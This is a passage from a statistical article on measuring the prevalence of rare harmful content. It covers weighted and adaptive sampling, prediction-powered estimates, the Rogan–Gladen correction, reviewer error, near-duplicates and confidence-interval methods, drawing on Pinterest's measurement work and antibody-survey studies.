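Pinterest chose its exponent by trial, but theory gives the best sampling rate if the chance of harm is known for each item. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived it for a classifier's error rate. Replacing errors with harms in their formula gives a sampling probability proportional to

√(h(1 − θ)² + (1 − h)θ²)

where h is the item's chance of being harmful. For a rare harm this is close to √(h + θ²), so sampling should follow the square root of the chance of harm. An item with a 4% chance deserves about 20 times the sampling rate of an item with a 0.01% chance, although it is 400 times as likely to be harmful.

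If a score were an accurate probability, the best exponent γ would therefore be about 0.5. Exponents of 1 and 2 probably did better in Pinterest's simulation because its scores were not probabilities, and the chance of a violation rose much more steeply than the score.

The 2010 method used the classifier's own probabilities in place of the unknown h. In a test on spam filtering, 70 labels chosen this way were about as accurate as 200 random ones. The method did worse than random sampling for a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that often assigned high probabilities to wrong predictions. The method rarely selected these mistakes because it treated high-probability predictions as likely to be correct. A harm detector that gives some kind of harm very low scores would cause the same problem.

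Adaptive designs reduce this dependence by learning from the labels how common positives are at each score. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, built one for checking whether records in two databases describe the same person or product. It works as follows:

1. Divide the items into bands by score, typically 30 to 60 of them.
2. Take the average score in each band as a first guess at its share of positives.
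3. Calculate how often to sample each band, using a formula for the lowest variance.
4. Draw a band at those rates, pick a random item from it, and ask a person to label the item.
5. Update the estimated share of positives in that band.
6. Return to step 3 and repeat until the labels run out.

Each label keeps the weight set by its selection probability at the time of the draw. Some draws, 0.1% in the experiments, are made at random instead of by the formula. Without them, a band whose estimated share of positives fell to zero might never get another label, and the estimate might not approach the true value however many labels people added.

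For rare harms, the share of items drawn at random should be much larger than 0.1%. At 0.1%, an item can count up to 1,000 times as much as it would in a random sample. With 5,000 labels, one harmful item with that weight would raise the estimated prevalence by 20 percentage points. If half the draws were random, the maximum weight would be 2, and one harmful item would add at most 0.04 points.

Marchant and Rubinstein measured performance by the F-measure, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. Their adaptive sampling method needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods when about one pair in 3,000 was a match, but it gave no advantage when half the items were positive. Dividing the items into bands and sampling every band at the same rate was little better than plain random sampling, even for rare matches.

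Learning the best sampling rates also takes labels. In one run, the estimated shares of positives settled after about 4,000 labels and the sampling rates after about 8,500. Adaptive methods have less to learn when the initial scores are accurate. *Needle in a Haystack*, a later paper by the same researchers, found that in this case they performed about as well as fixed sampling based on the scores.

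That paper extends the method to any measure that can be calculated from averages, including prevalence and the false-positive rate. After 2,000 labels, its method had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on all but one dataset. On one set of product records with about 1,000 non-matches per match, random sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favored likely matches. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random sampling would need at least ten times as many labels to reach the same error.

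*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) studied even smaller budgets, for image classifiers whose categories made up at most 0.1% of a dataset. Its method labels a batch of ten images, uses the labels to convert scores into probabilities, uses those probabilities to sample a batch twice as large, and repeats. The sampling formula comes from *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010). The method matched the accuracy of competing approaches with up to ten times fewer labels. With about 100 labels, its F-measure estimate had a variance of 0.005, compared with 0.003 for random sets of 50,000 images.

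Part of that saving comes from sampling only from the highest-scoring items, which is risky for estimating prevalence. The method starts with a pool about six times as large as the set the classifier marks positive and widens it each round. In the running example, the first round would cover about 65,000 of the million items, and harmful items outside that pool would have no chance of being selected. Poms and colleagues accept a slight bias in exchange for much lower variance. A team measuring prevalence can't know that the bias is slight without labeling some of the excluded items.

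### Prediction-powered estimates

Machine labels can also make an ordinary random sample more precise. Suppose people label n random items and find that a share ȳ is harmful. A machine has labeled the same items, flagging a share p_s, as well as all the traffic, flagging a share p. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the three numbers:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p − p_s)

If the sample contains a larger share of flagged items than the traffic does, it probably also contains too many harmful ones, so the second term lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 gives the direct count, and the original form of PPI sets it to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

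The Rogan–Gladen correction belongs to the same family when its validation set is a random sample of the traffic. Within that sample, ȳ equals (p_s − f)/(r − f) exactly, if f and r are the rates measured there. Substituting this into the corrected estimate gives

(p − f)/(r − f) = ȳ + (p − p_s)/(r − f)

So the correction is a prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1/(r − f), which is 1.12 in the running example. The best λ is the precision of the flags minus the share of unflagged items that are harmful, or about 0.08. The correction adjusts the direct count about 14 times too strongly, which adds the noise of the false positives to the estimate.

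This also shows that the original PPI is more precise than the correction. The variance grows with the squared distance between λ and its best value, which is never above 1. The correction's λ, 1/(r − f), is above 1 for any imperfect detector that does better than chance, so the original PPI, with λ = 1, is always closer to the best value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI's variance is strictly smaller than the correction's in large samples. The paper also constructs an estimator from the efficient influence function, which is used to find the lowest variance any method can achieve, and proves that this estimator is equivalent to PPI++ for yes-or-no labels in large samples. In its simulations, both PPI and the new estimator had less bias and more efficient intervals than the correction across a wide range of settings. Fiedler notes that the advantage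 was greatest for poor judges.

For a rare harm, these differences are large. With a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a tolerance of 50%, the variance formulas give these numbers of random human labels, assuming the machine has labeled unlimited traffic:

| Machine's false-positive rate | Direct count | Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI with λ = 1 | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,400 | 194,000 | 154,000 | 14,200 |
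| 0.1% | 15,400 | 20,700 | 16,900 | 8,800 |
| 0.01% | 15,400 | 3,600 | 3,100 | 2,900 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, PPI++ doesn't make the estimate worse, as the correction does, but it saves only about 7% of the labels that a direct count needs. Machine labels become valuable when false positives are rarer than harmful items. The last row is optimistic, because a random sample of 2,900 contains only about three harmful items.

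PPI++ also needs human labels from the traffic it measures, so the correction remains useful when f and r have to come from elsewhere.

### Combining machine labels with score bands

A stratified version of the prediction-powered estimate applies the formula within each score band, with a separate λ for each, and adds the results in proportion to the bands' sizes. An active version lets people check some items more often than others. It starts with the average machine label over all the traffic and adds a weighted average of the machine's errors:

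θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ + (1/N) · Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum covers every item, and the second covers only those that people checked. Here mᵢ is the machine's label, yᵢ is the human label and πᵢ is the probability that a person checks the item. The second sum corrects for the machine's mistakes on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the machine is often wrong. The estimate is more precise when people mostly check items that the machine is likely to mislabel.

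If the only machine label is the detector's score, these versions add little to the band design, which already uses the score to choose and weight the labels. A second labeler, such as an LLM with the full policy text, can add new information. Suppose this LLM has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the detector's. In the lowest band, it would flag 18 of the 20 harmful items and about 900 harmless ones. The stratified version with random checks would reduce the variance in that band by less than 2%, although the band takes nearly half of the 1,250 labels. The active version does better because people can concentrate on the 918 flagged items.

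### When a language model replaces the reviewers

An LLM can label the whole sample instead of humans. Dobi and colleagues report that LLM labeling cut Pinterest's labeling costs by a factor of more than ten and made daily measurement practical. But an LLM is itself a detector with a false-positive rate, and weighting can magnify its mistakes.

If the LLM above labeled the 1,250 items from the four bands, it would on average flag about 43 correctly and only about 1.2 wrongly, so its precision in the sample would be about 97%. But half of those wrong flags would fall in the lowest band, where each label represents 1,500 items. After weighting, the false positives would add about 1,000 items to the count, as many as are actually harmful. The estimate would average 0.19% instead of 0.1%.

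The team could estimate the LLM's false-positive rate and subtract its effect, but that estimate also requires many human labels. If the LLM's false-positive rate and the prevalence are both 0.1%, the correction needs about 19,000 human-labeled negatives for a tolerance of 50%. Taking those negatives from a score-weighted sample can increase the number needed. If the LLM makes mistakes equally often at every score, its false-positive rate is unrelated to the weights, and Kish's formula applies. At the ratio of 0.43 in Pinterest's simulation, it would take about 44,000 score-weighted negatives to match 19,000 equally weighted ones.

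Having people reread the items that the LLM flags takes much less work. In the sample of 1,250, that is about 45 items, and people can remove the false positives among them without knowing how often false positives occur. Pinterest does something similar when a weekly change triggers an alert. It reruns the LLM on the same items and has policy experts review the positives that most influence the estimate before accepting the change as real.

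With this check in place, the LLM can also reduce the heavy weights. Suppose it labels 100,000 items from the lowest band instead of 600. It would flag about 102, two of them harmful, and people would read only those. Each sampled item would represent 9 others instead of 1,500, so finding one harm would raise the estimate by 0.0009 percentage points instead of 0.15.

The count of two harmful items is too low if the LLM missed any, and its recall on low-scoring items may be much lower than 90%. Harms that the first detector scores near zero are probably unusual or well disguised, so a second model may miss many of the same ones. Showing that missed harm in this band is at most 0.05% of traffic therefore still takes about 5,400 human labels on items that the LLM passed.

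## Collecting negatives and labels that can be trusted

The sample sizes calculated so far account only for chance error. They assume that the labeled negatives resemble the harmless items in the traffic, that all of them are harmless, that reviewers judge them correctly, and that each label adds independent information. If one of the first three assumptions fails, the estimate of f is biased, and more labels only narrow the interval around a wrong value. If the last one fails, the interval is narrower than the data justify. Even small failures matter, because in the running example the tolerance of plus or minus 50% allows the estimate of f to be off by only 0.0445 percentage points.

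### Harmless benchmarks and harmless traffic

Public collections of harmless prompts are the easiest negatives to get, but f depends on the mix of prompts, which differs between collections. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector of harmful prompts, in versions built on four language models, on seven harmless collections. No version flagged any of the school mathematics problems or programming tasks. On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions for an assistant, the false-positive rates ranged from 2.9% to 6.1%. The averages over all seven collections were between 1.1% and 1.4%, but they apply only to traffic with the same mix.

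Harder prompts can produce a false-positive rate far above the one seen in deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that protect a language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Yet the paper reports that the filters did not refuse a significant amount of user traffic.

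*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. Detectors that were nearly perfect on data like their training set still blocked a large share of harmless questions about security. The paper warns against treating these rates as forecasts for deployment. Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false positives on the benchmark's own curated prompts, but barely changed them on prompts from outside sources, which were closer to real traffic. A team that validated only on the curated prompts would have overestimated how much the training reduced f for its users.

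A detector can also raise far more false alarms on real conversations than on a benchmark. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors on its own benchmark and then ran them on about 1,000 chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. One detector flagged 11.6% of the chats with the threshold from the benchmark's first version and 20% with the threshold from a paraphrased version. Two others flagged none, which by the rule of three shows only that their rates were below about 0.3%.

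If a benchmark gave an f of 0.5% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate in the running example would be 0.66%, more than six times the true prevalence. If it gave an f of 1.5%, the estimate would be −0.46%.

Gold sets, which hold labels from policy experts, have the same limitation. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes one that deliberately includes extra rare content and edge cases. The team uses a model to find items unlike those already in the set, and experts label these next. To track how far the set differs from production, the team sorts images into 256 groups by content and compares each group's share of the set with its share of production. Such a set is good for finding a labeler's weaknesses, but its raw false-positive rate is unsuitable for the correction.

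Weighting can correct part of the mismatch. Rosin and colleagues use it to make a convenience sample of blood tests represent a whole population. They calculate the positive rate in each demographic group and weight it by the group's known share of the population. The same calculation works for f, with kinds of traffic as the groups. It assumes that the sampled items in each group are typical of that group, and the rate can't be estimated for a group without labeled negatives. Since f must be accurate to a few hundredths of a percentage point, drawing the negatives at random from the deployed traffic is much safer.

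Like Pinterest's validation items, these negatives need the same weights as the metric. Suppose a tenth of harmless posts get half of all views, and the detector wrongly flags 1.8% of these popular posts and 0.2% of the others. Counting each post once gives an f of 0.36%, but weighting posts by views gives 1%, which is the rate that applies when the metric is a share of views.

### Variation between sites

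Negatives from real traffic can still come from the wrong place, such as another product, country or language. In the Santa Clara County antibody survey, for example, Cai and colleagues treated 3,324 known negatives as one sample with a single false-positive rate, but the samples came from 13 separate studies. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists each study's results. Seven studies, including one with 1,102 samples, had no false positives, while four small studies had 11 among a total of 341 samples.

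Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. The pooled rate is 16/3,324, or 0.48%. At that rate, the study with 1,102 samples should have had about five false positives, and it would have had none only one time in 200. The four small studies should have had one or two in total.

*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) therefore lets each study have its own specificity. Its model assumes that the log odds of specificity, log[(1 − f)/f], are normally distributed across studies, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ estimated partly from the data. Pooling all the studies amounts to setting σ to zero. The paper's preferred analysis puts μ at about 5.2 and σ at about 0.72, which implies a typical false-positive rate of 0.5% and rates between 0.26% and 1.1% in about two thirds of studies.

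The Santa Clara survey's own false-positive rate could then be from 0.1% to 1.3%, and only 1.5% of participants tested positive. The interval for prevalence is 0.1% to 2.1%, compared with 0.68% to 1.87% in the pooled analysis by Cai and colleagues. In an earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman got an interval of 0.3% to 2.4% and attributed most of its extra width to possible differences between laboratories.

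A simpler version of the model shows why more labels from the same site don't solve the problem. Let τ be the standard deviation of f between sites. If a team labels n negatives at each of J sites and uses the average rate at a new site, the variance of the error in f is

τ²(1 + 1/J) + f(1 − f)/(Jn)

Adding labels per site shrinks only the second term. Adding sites also shrinks the 1/J in the first term, but the error never falls below τ because the new site still differs from the average.

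Suppose τ is 0.1 percentage points in the running example, so that most sites have an f between 0.8% and 1.2%. With unlimited labels from one other site, the 95% margin is 0.28 points on f and 0.31 points on the prevalence, which is three times the true prevalence. Unlimited labels from an unlimited number of sites would reduce the margin on the prevalence only to 0.22 points. Even then, a tolerance of 50% would require a τ of at most 0.023 points. Gelman and Carpenter found variation that, for a detector with an f of 1%, would give a τ about 30 times that limit.

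Harm detectors may vary less than antibody tests, but measuring the variation takes many sites. Only three studies in the Santa Clara data measured the test's sensitivity, and Gelman and Carpenter found that three were too few to show how much sensitivity differs between sites. When they made only weak assumptions about this variation, the upper end of the prevalence interval rose to 16%. They narrowed the interval by assuming large differences were unlikely. A company with validation sets from two or three products would have to make a similar assumption about f.

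The reliable solution is to label negatives at the site whose prevalence the team wants to know. If reviewers can see that site's flagged items, labeling about 175 of them takes far less work than studying dozens of other sites.

### Negatives that contain harm

Unlabeled traffic can't serve as the set of negatives, even when only 0.1% of it is harmful. If the detector flags a fraction p of that traffic, the false-positive rate measured on it is also p. The correction subtracts this rate from the flagged fraction, so the estimated prevalence is zero whatever the true prevalence is.

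More generally, suppose a share c of the supposed negatives is harmful and the detector catches these items as often as any other harm. The measured false-positive rate is then f + c(r − f), and the corrected estimate becomes

(θ − c) / (1 − c)

Each percentage point of contamination in the negatives lowers the prevalence estimate by about one point. In the running example, if 0.05% of the negatives are harmful, a true prevalence of 0.1% is estimated as 0.05%. To limit this error to a tenth of the prevalence, the contamination rate c must be at most 0.01%.

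By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 items in a pool are harmful takes a random sample of 30,000 labels without a single harmful item. It is better to find a pool whose origin rules out the harm. For example, blood donated in 2019 or earlier could hardly have contained antibodies to the COVID-19 virus, which had barely begun to spread.

A few harms have a starting date. If a new scam appeared in June, chat logs from April can't contain requests for help with it, so the detector can score 192,000 of them without any human labels. The logs must otherwise resemble current traffic, and f may have changed since April. Most harms, such as encouraging self-harm, have no starting date, and a pool of conversations without the harm usually also lacks the harmless conversations that resemble it. For example, mathematics problems don't encourage self-harm, but testing a self-harm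 detector on them shows almost nothing about how it treats conversations about grief.

Many collections are assumed to be harmless without having been fully checked. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested safety classifiers on responses to five public datasets, mostly of mathematics, programming and general questions. Its own classifier had average false-positive rates (FPRs) of 0.04% and 0.01% on the responses of two language models. The report calls these "apparent FPRs" because nobody had exhaustively checked the datasets for unsafe content. If one response in 10,000 were unsafe and the classifier correctly flagged it, that would be enough to explain the 0.01% rate.

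A negative label may also refer to a harm different from the one the detector targets. *Stateful Guardrails* used a test set divided by whether risk builds up over several turns of a conversation. Many of the negatives were direct, single-turn attacks, so the paper does not treat the share of negatives flagged as a false-positive rate for harmless traffic.

For its ShareGPT test, the paper instead removed chats containing known unsafe keywords. This reduces contamination, but it also removes harmless chats that use the same words, and detectors are especially likely to flag those chats by mistake. In the running example, a filter that removed a tenth of the false positives and few other negatives would lower the measured f to 0.9% and double the estimated prevalence.

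### Reviewer error

Human reviewers also make false positives, and even a low rate can cause a large error when most flags are wrong. In the running example, 8.26% of flagged items are harmful and 91.74% are harmless. If reviewers label 5% of the harmless items harmful, they add 4.6 percentage points to the estimated precision of the flags, raising it to 12.8%. If they also miss 5% of the harmful items, the estimate is 12.4%, still about 1.5 times the true value. The prevalence estimate rises by the same proportion, from 0.1% to about 0.15%, and labeling ten times as many flags would not correct it.

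Labeling random negatives instead does not avoid the problem. If reviewers call 5% of the false positives harmful, those items leave the set of negatives and f appears to be 0.95% rather than 1%. With recall known from elsewhere, the corrected estimate is about 0.16%. If reviewers instead overlook a tenth of the harmful items in a random sample, those items are counted as negatives and the corrected estimate falls by about a tenth.

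Unflagged items require even more care because they make up nearly all the traffic. Suppose reviewers read 6,000 of them to put an upper limit on missed harm, and wrongly call one in 1,000 harmful. They would mistakenly report six missed harms on average. After weighting, these errors would add 0.1% of traffic to the estimate, doubling it.

Some disagreements are about how the harm is defined, and more careful reading can't settle them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated the share of developers' security rules for a coding assistant that have a matching built-in control. The share was 16.6% according to a classifier, but 4.4% under a strict standard that human annotators had agreed on. The paper concludes that the choice of standard affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

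Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Two reviewers who each marked one item in 1,000 as harmful at random would agree on 99.8% of items. Pinterest therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides by the largest value that difference could have. But Tian and colleagues point out that reviewers can agree and still be wrong if they all misunderstand the policy in the same way. Their team checks kappa together with accuracy on the gold set, and retrains reviewers on the relevant part of the policy when agreement is high but accuracy is low.

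### Pinterest's comparison of reviewers

Dobi and colleagues measured how much repeat review helps in two policy areas at Pinterest. They compared several ways of labeling with a single review by a trained professional who was not a policy expert, and scored all of them against gold sets labeled by experts. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Labeler | False-positive rate, area A | False-positive rate, area B | Recall, area A | Recall, area B |
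|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | −1.9 | −1.3 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −2.7 | −0.6 | −8.0 | −7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | +3.7 | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 | −14.0 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three LLM calls | −2.7 | +0.6 | −5.0 | −0.4 |

Only the majority vote of three people improved both rates in both areas. The LLM panel had fewer false positives than a single person in area A, where the team had tuned the prompts to avoid them, and slightly more in area B, where experts had not yet reviewed the prompt.

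Pinterest does not publish the underlying rates, but the differences set a lower limit on the single reviewer's false-positive rate, because a rate can't be below zero. The labeler had 2.7 points fewer false positives than a single reviewer, so that reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. In area B, it was at least 1.3%. On a separate gold set for adult content, Tian and colleagues found that a three-person majority reduced the false-positive rate by 2.8 points, so single reviewers wrongly marked at least 2.8% of the harmless items.

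These rates come from gold sets with many difficult items, so they aren't good estimates of reviewers' error rates on ordinary traffic. Flagged items are probably closer in difficulty to a gold set, so the 5% in the example above is plausible.

The prompt a model receives can matter more than whether a person or a model assigns the labels. On the adult-content set, GPT-5's false-positive rate was 0.5 points lower than a single reviewer's when its prompt was written to minimize false positives, and 16.5 points higher when its prompt balanced both kinds of error.

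### Repeat review, adjudication and blinding

If three reviewers each wrongly call 5% of harmless items harmful, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will wrongly call only 0.7% of them harmful. In the running example, the estimated precision of the flags would then be about 8.9% instead of 12.8%. The gain is usually smaller because reviewers tend to mislabel the same borderline items. A majority vote also can't correct a misunderstanding that all three share.

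Having an expert check every item that reviewers labeled harmful takes fewer labels than reviewing every item two more times, and it can correct mistakes the reviewers share. A sample of 175 flagged items contains about 14 harmful ones, and reviewers with a 5% error rate would wrongly label about eight more as harmful. The expert would reread only these 22 or so items, while the two extra reviews would take 350 more labels.

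This check doesn't correct items that reviewers wrongly called harmless. A 5% miss rate would affect less than one of the 175 flags on average, so the remaining error is small. A team can check the miss rate by also giving the expert some items that reviewers judged harmless. Hiding the reviewers' verdicts keeps them from influencing the expert's.

Knowing that a detector flagged an item may influence the first reviewer too. The audit in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) shows how to hide part of this information. A coder checked 67 language-model responses that a filter had marked as refusals, without being told which model had written each one or which phrase had triggered the filter, and confirmed 63 of them. The coding could not be blind to the flag itself because the batch contained only flagged responses.

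Wrongly confirming 5% of false positives matters less when precision is as high as 94%, because it would raise measured precision by only 0.3 points. For a rare harm, reviewers should get flagged and unflagged items in one shuffled queue, with scores and flags hidden. A team that samples from both groups already has the items it needs. Some reviewers will still guess that an alarming item was flagged.

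### Near-duplicates

Correct labels provide less information when many items are nearly the same. Suppose a business sends a chatbot thousands of messages that differ only in the customer's name. If the detector wrongly flags one, it will probably flag the rest, so labeling 20 of them is not much more informative than labeling one. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

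1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sampled items in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results for two harmless items in the same group. If ρ is 0, grouping makes no difference. If ρ is 1, the detector flags either all the items in a group or none, and each group counts as a single label.

Suppose the 192,000 negatives in the running example consist of 9,600 templates with 20 conversations each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the labels give as much precision as about 18,300 independent ones. The tolerance widens from 50% to 162%, and the study can no longer show that there is any harm. Even a ρ of 0.05 nearly doubles the variance and widens the tolerance to 70%.

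Labeling more conversations from the same templates adds little information. With a ρ of 0.5, 9,600 templates can provide at most as much information as 19,200 independent labels, however many copies of each are labeled. Labeling one conversation from each template would provide about half as much information as labeling all 192,000, with a twentieth of the work. If some templates are more common than others, each label should be weighted by the number of copies of its template in the traffic.

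The formula also applies to sites, which are very large groups. If f varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, ρ is only about 0.0001. But when all 192,000 labels come from one site, m is 192,000 and the design effect is about 20. Those labels then estimate the average f across sites less precisely than 10,000 labels spread over many sites would.

Generated test data are especially likely to contain near-duplicates. *BACGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that blocks web requests that users are not authorized to make. It blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests from a traffic generator, and the paper gives an upper limit of 0.22% for its false-positive rate. That limit treats the requests as independent, but fixed rules make 88% to 90% of the guard's decisions, so similar requests usually get the same answer. If the generator had made 20 versions of each request and the guard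 gave all 20 the same answer, the test would have included only about 87 independent requests, and the upper limit would be about 3.4%. A separate test with an automated browser reached parts of the applications that the synthetic requests missed.

Near-duplicates can also dominate a sample of flagged items, because one template that triggers the detector can produce hundreds of flags. If every template contributes five items to the sample, and each template's items are either all harmful or all harmless, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5. A team would then need to label 875 flagged items instead of 175, or it could label one item from each of 175 templates.

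## Computing an interval and reporting the result

A corrected prevalence is computed from six counts: the items scored and how many were flagged, the labeled negatives and how many were false positives, and the labeled positives and how many the detector caught. If all six counts are large, the delta method is enough. It puts the observed rates into the variance formula, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. If there are only a few false positives, the interval is often too narrow and too high, which overstates the prevalence of harm.

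Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the running example, with prevalence still at 0.1% and recall at 90%. It flags 0.19% of traffic. A team scores 10 million items and has 200 labeled positives and 3,000 labeled negatives. The detector should flag about three of the negatives, but in one such validation set in 20 it flags none. The estimate of the false-positive rate f is then zero, and so is its estimated variance. The delta method puts the prevalence at 0.21%, with an interval from 0.20% to 0.22%, which excludes the true value of 0.1%.

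With one false positive, the interval runs from 0.101% to 0.247% and still narrowly excludes the true prevalence. About a fifth of validation sets contain at most one false positive, so the nominal 95% interval lies entirely above the true value about 20% of the time. It lies entirely below it less than 0.5% of the time. Almost all the errors fall on one side because the same count determines both the estimate of f and its standard error. A validation set with unusually few false positives makes the prevalence look too high and the estimate look more precise than it is.

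The bootstrap has the same weakness. Its simplest form draws new values of p, f and r from binomial distributions with the observed rates and recalculates the prevalence, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. If the validation set has no false positives, every draw of f is zero, and the interval in the example is again about 0.20% to 0.22%.

Cai and colleagues measured how often these intervals contain the true value. For each specificity, they simulated 1,000 datasets, each with a survey of 3,330 people, 157 known positives and 371 known negatives. They set the prevalence to 1.2% and the sensitivity to 83%. Their delta method used a logit transformation, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. The exact method in the last column is described below.

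| Specificity | False positives expected | Delta method | Bootstrap | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 11 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 3.7 | 93.2% | 92.8% | 97.6% |
| 99.6% | 1.5 | 88.6% | 89.8% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 0 | 94.8% | 96.2% | 98.2% |

The simple methods do well again in the last row only because an estimate of zero false positives is correct there. With 3,324 known negatives and a specificity of 99.6%, about 13 false positives are expected, and the intervals from both simple methods contained the true value about 95% of the time. The delta method is therefore usually adequate for the large validation sets that rare harms require, but it fails for very good detectors and small validation sets.

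### The Lang–Reiczigel adjustment

Lang and Reiczigel published a simple repair in 2014, which Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges. It adds a few imaginary observations to each sample, so that no estimated rate can be exactly 0 or 1. Let k be the number of false positives among n₀ negatives, h the number of harmful items caught among n₁ positives, and z = 1.96. The adjusted rates are

f̃ = (k + 1)/(n₀ + 2),  r̃ = (h + 1)/(n₁ + 2),  p̃ = (Np + z²/2)/(N + z²)

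and the adjusted prevalence is θ̃ = (p̃ − f̃)/(r̃ − f̃). The variances of the three adjusted rates are

V_f = f̃(1 − f̃)/(n₀ + 2),  V_r = r̃(1 − r̃)/(n₁ + 2),  V_p = p̃(1 − p̃)/(N + z²)

The interval is then

θ̃ + d ± z · √[V_p + (1 − θ̃)²V_f + θ̃²V_r] / (r̃ − f̃)

where d = 2z²[θ̃V_r − (1 − θ̃)V_f] is a small shift of the center. Ends that fall outside the range from 0 to 1 are cut off there.

In the example with no false positives among 3,000 negatives, f̃ is 1/3,002, or 0.033%, and the interval runs from 0.102% to 0.249%, which still narrowly misses the true value. With one false positive, the interval runs from 0.03% to 0.24% and contains the true value. The adjustment therefore reduces the share of intervals that are too high from about 20% to about 5%. For a 95% interval with balanced errors, that share should be only 2.5%.

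Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, found this imbalance in simulations of a small survey. Each simulation surveyed 100 people and estimated the test's sensitivity from 60 known positives and its specificity from 300 known negatives. They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of prevalence (0.5% to 2%), sensitivity and specificity (both 75% to 100%). The Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true prevalence in about 95% of runs, or more when specificity was perfect. But in most settings, the whole interval lay above the true prevalence in more than 2.5% of runs.

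This kind of error matters most when the lower end of the interval supports a claim, such as "at least 0.1% of conversations are harmful". Even with 95% overall coverage, such a claim will be wrong more than 2.5% of the time if most of the misses are intervals that lie entirely above the true rate.

### Melding

Bayer and colleagues propose another method, called melding, which kept this error below 2.5% in the same simulations. It starts from the exact binomial interval for each rate, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. That interval comes from two beta distributions. For k false positives among n₀ negatives, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n₀ − k + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n₀ − k). Melding uses the entire distributions instead of only their limits:

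1. For the lower end of the prevalence interval, draw p from its lower distribution and f and r from their upper distributions.
2. Calculate the corrected prevalence, setting impossible values to 0 or 1.
3. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th percentile.
4. For the upper end, draw p from its upper distribution and f and r from their lower ones, and take the 97.5th percentile.

In the example with no false positives, the upper distribution for f extends to about 0.12%, and the melded interval is about 0.07% to 0.22%, which contains the true value. The interval's lower end accounts for how high f could be, which the delta method and the bootstrap don't do when the observed f is zero. However, melded intervals are often wider than necessary.

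For weighted samples with accurate labels, Bayer and colleagues use an interval based on the gamma distribution. They calculate its upper end as if reviewers had found one more harmful item, whose weight equals the largest in the sample.

When reviewers find no harm in the two lower of the four score bands, the 1,250 labels give an estimate of 0.089%. The delta method gives an interval of about 0.06% to 0.11%, while the gamma interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.61%. The gamma interval's upper end is higher because reviewers read only 600 of the 900,000 items in the lowest band.

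In simulations with very uneven weights and harm concentrated in the most heavily weighted groups, two standard survey intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The gamma interval maintained 95% coverage throughout, but it was often two or three times as wide as the standard intervals. When the sample also needs correcting for detector errors, Bayer and colleagues meld the gamma distributions with the beta distributions for f and r.

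### Exact test inversion

The exact method of Cai and colleagues tests every possible prevalence and keeps those that the data cannot rule out. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a 99.9% interval for each of p, f and r.
2. Pick a candidate prevalence and list many combinations of the three rates that lie within those intervals and imply that prevalence.
3. For each combination, simulate new data and count how often the estimate is at least as far from the candidate, in standard errors, as the real one. This share is the p-value.
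4. Take the largest p-value over all the combinations.
5. Keep the candidate if that p-value is at least 0.047. The threshold is slightly below 0.05 to allow for the chance that a 99.9% interval misses its rate.

The candidates that remain form the interval. Because each one is tested at the values of f and r most favorable to it, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for any sample size, apart from simulation error. The calculation took about half a minute on a desktop computer.

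A faster version fixes the recall r at its observed value, and in the simulations its intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time or more. Fixing the flagged rate as well worked poorly, with coverage falling to 46% when specificity was perfect. The guarantee applies only to unweighted samples. For weighted samples, the method has to estimate how much the weights increase the variance.

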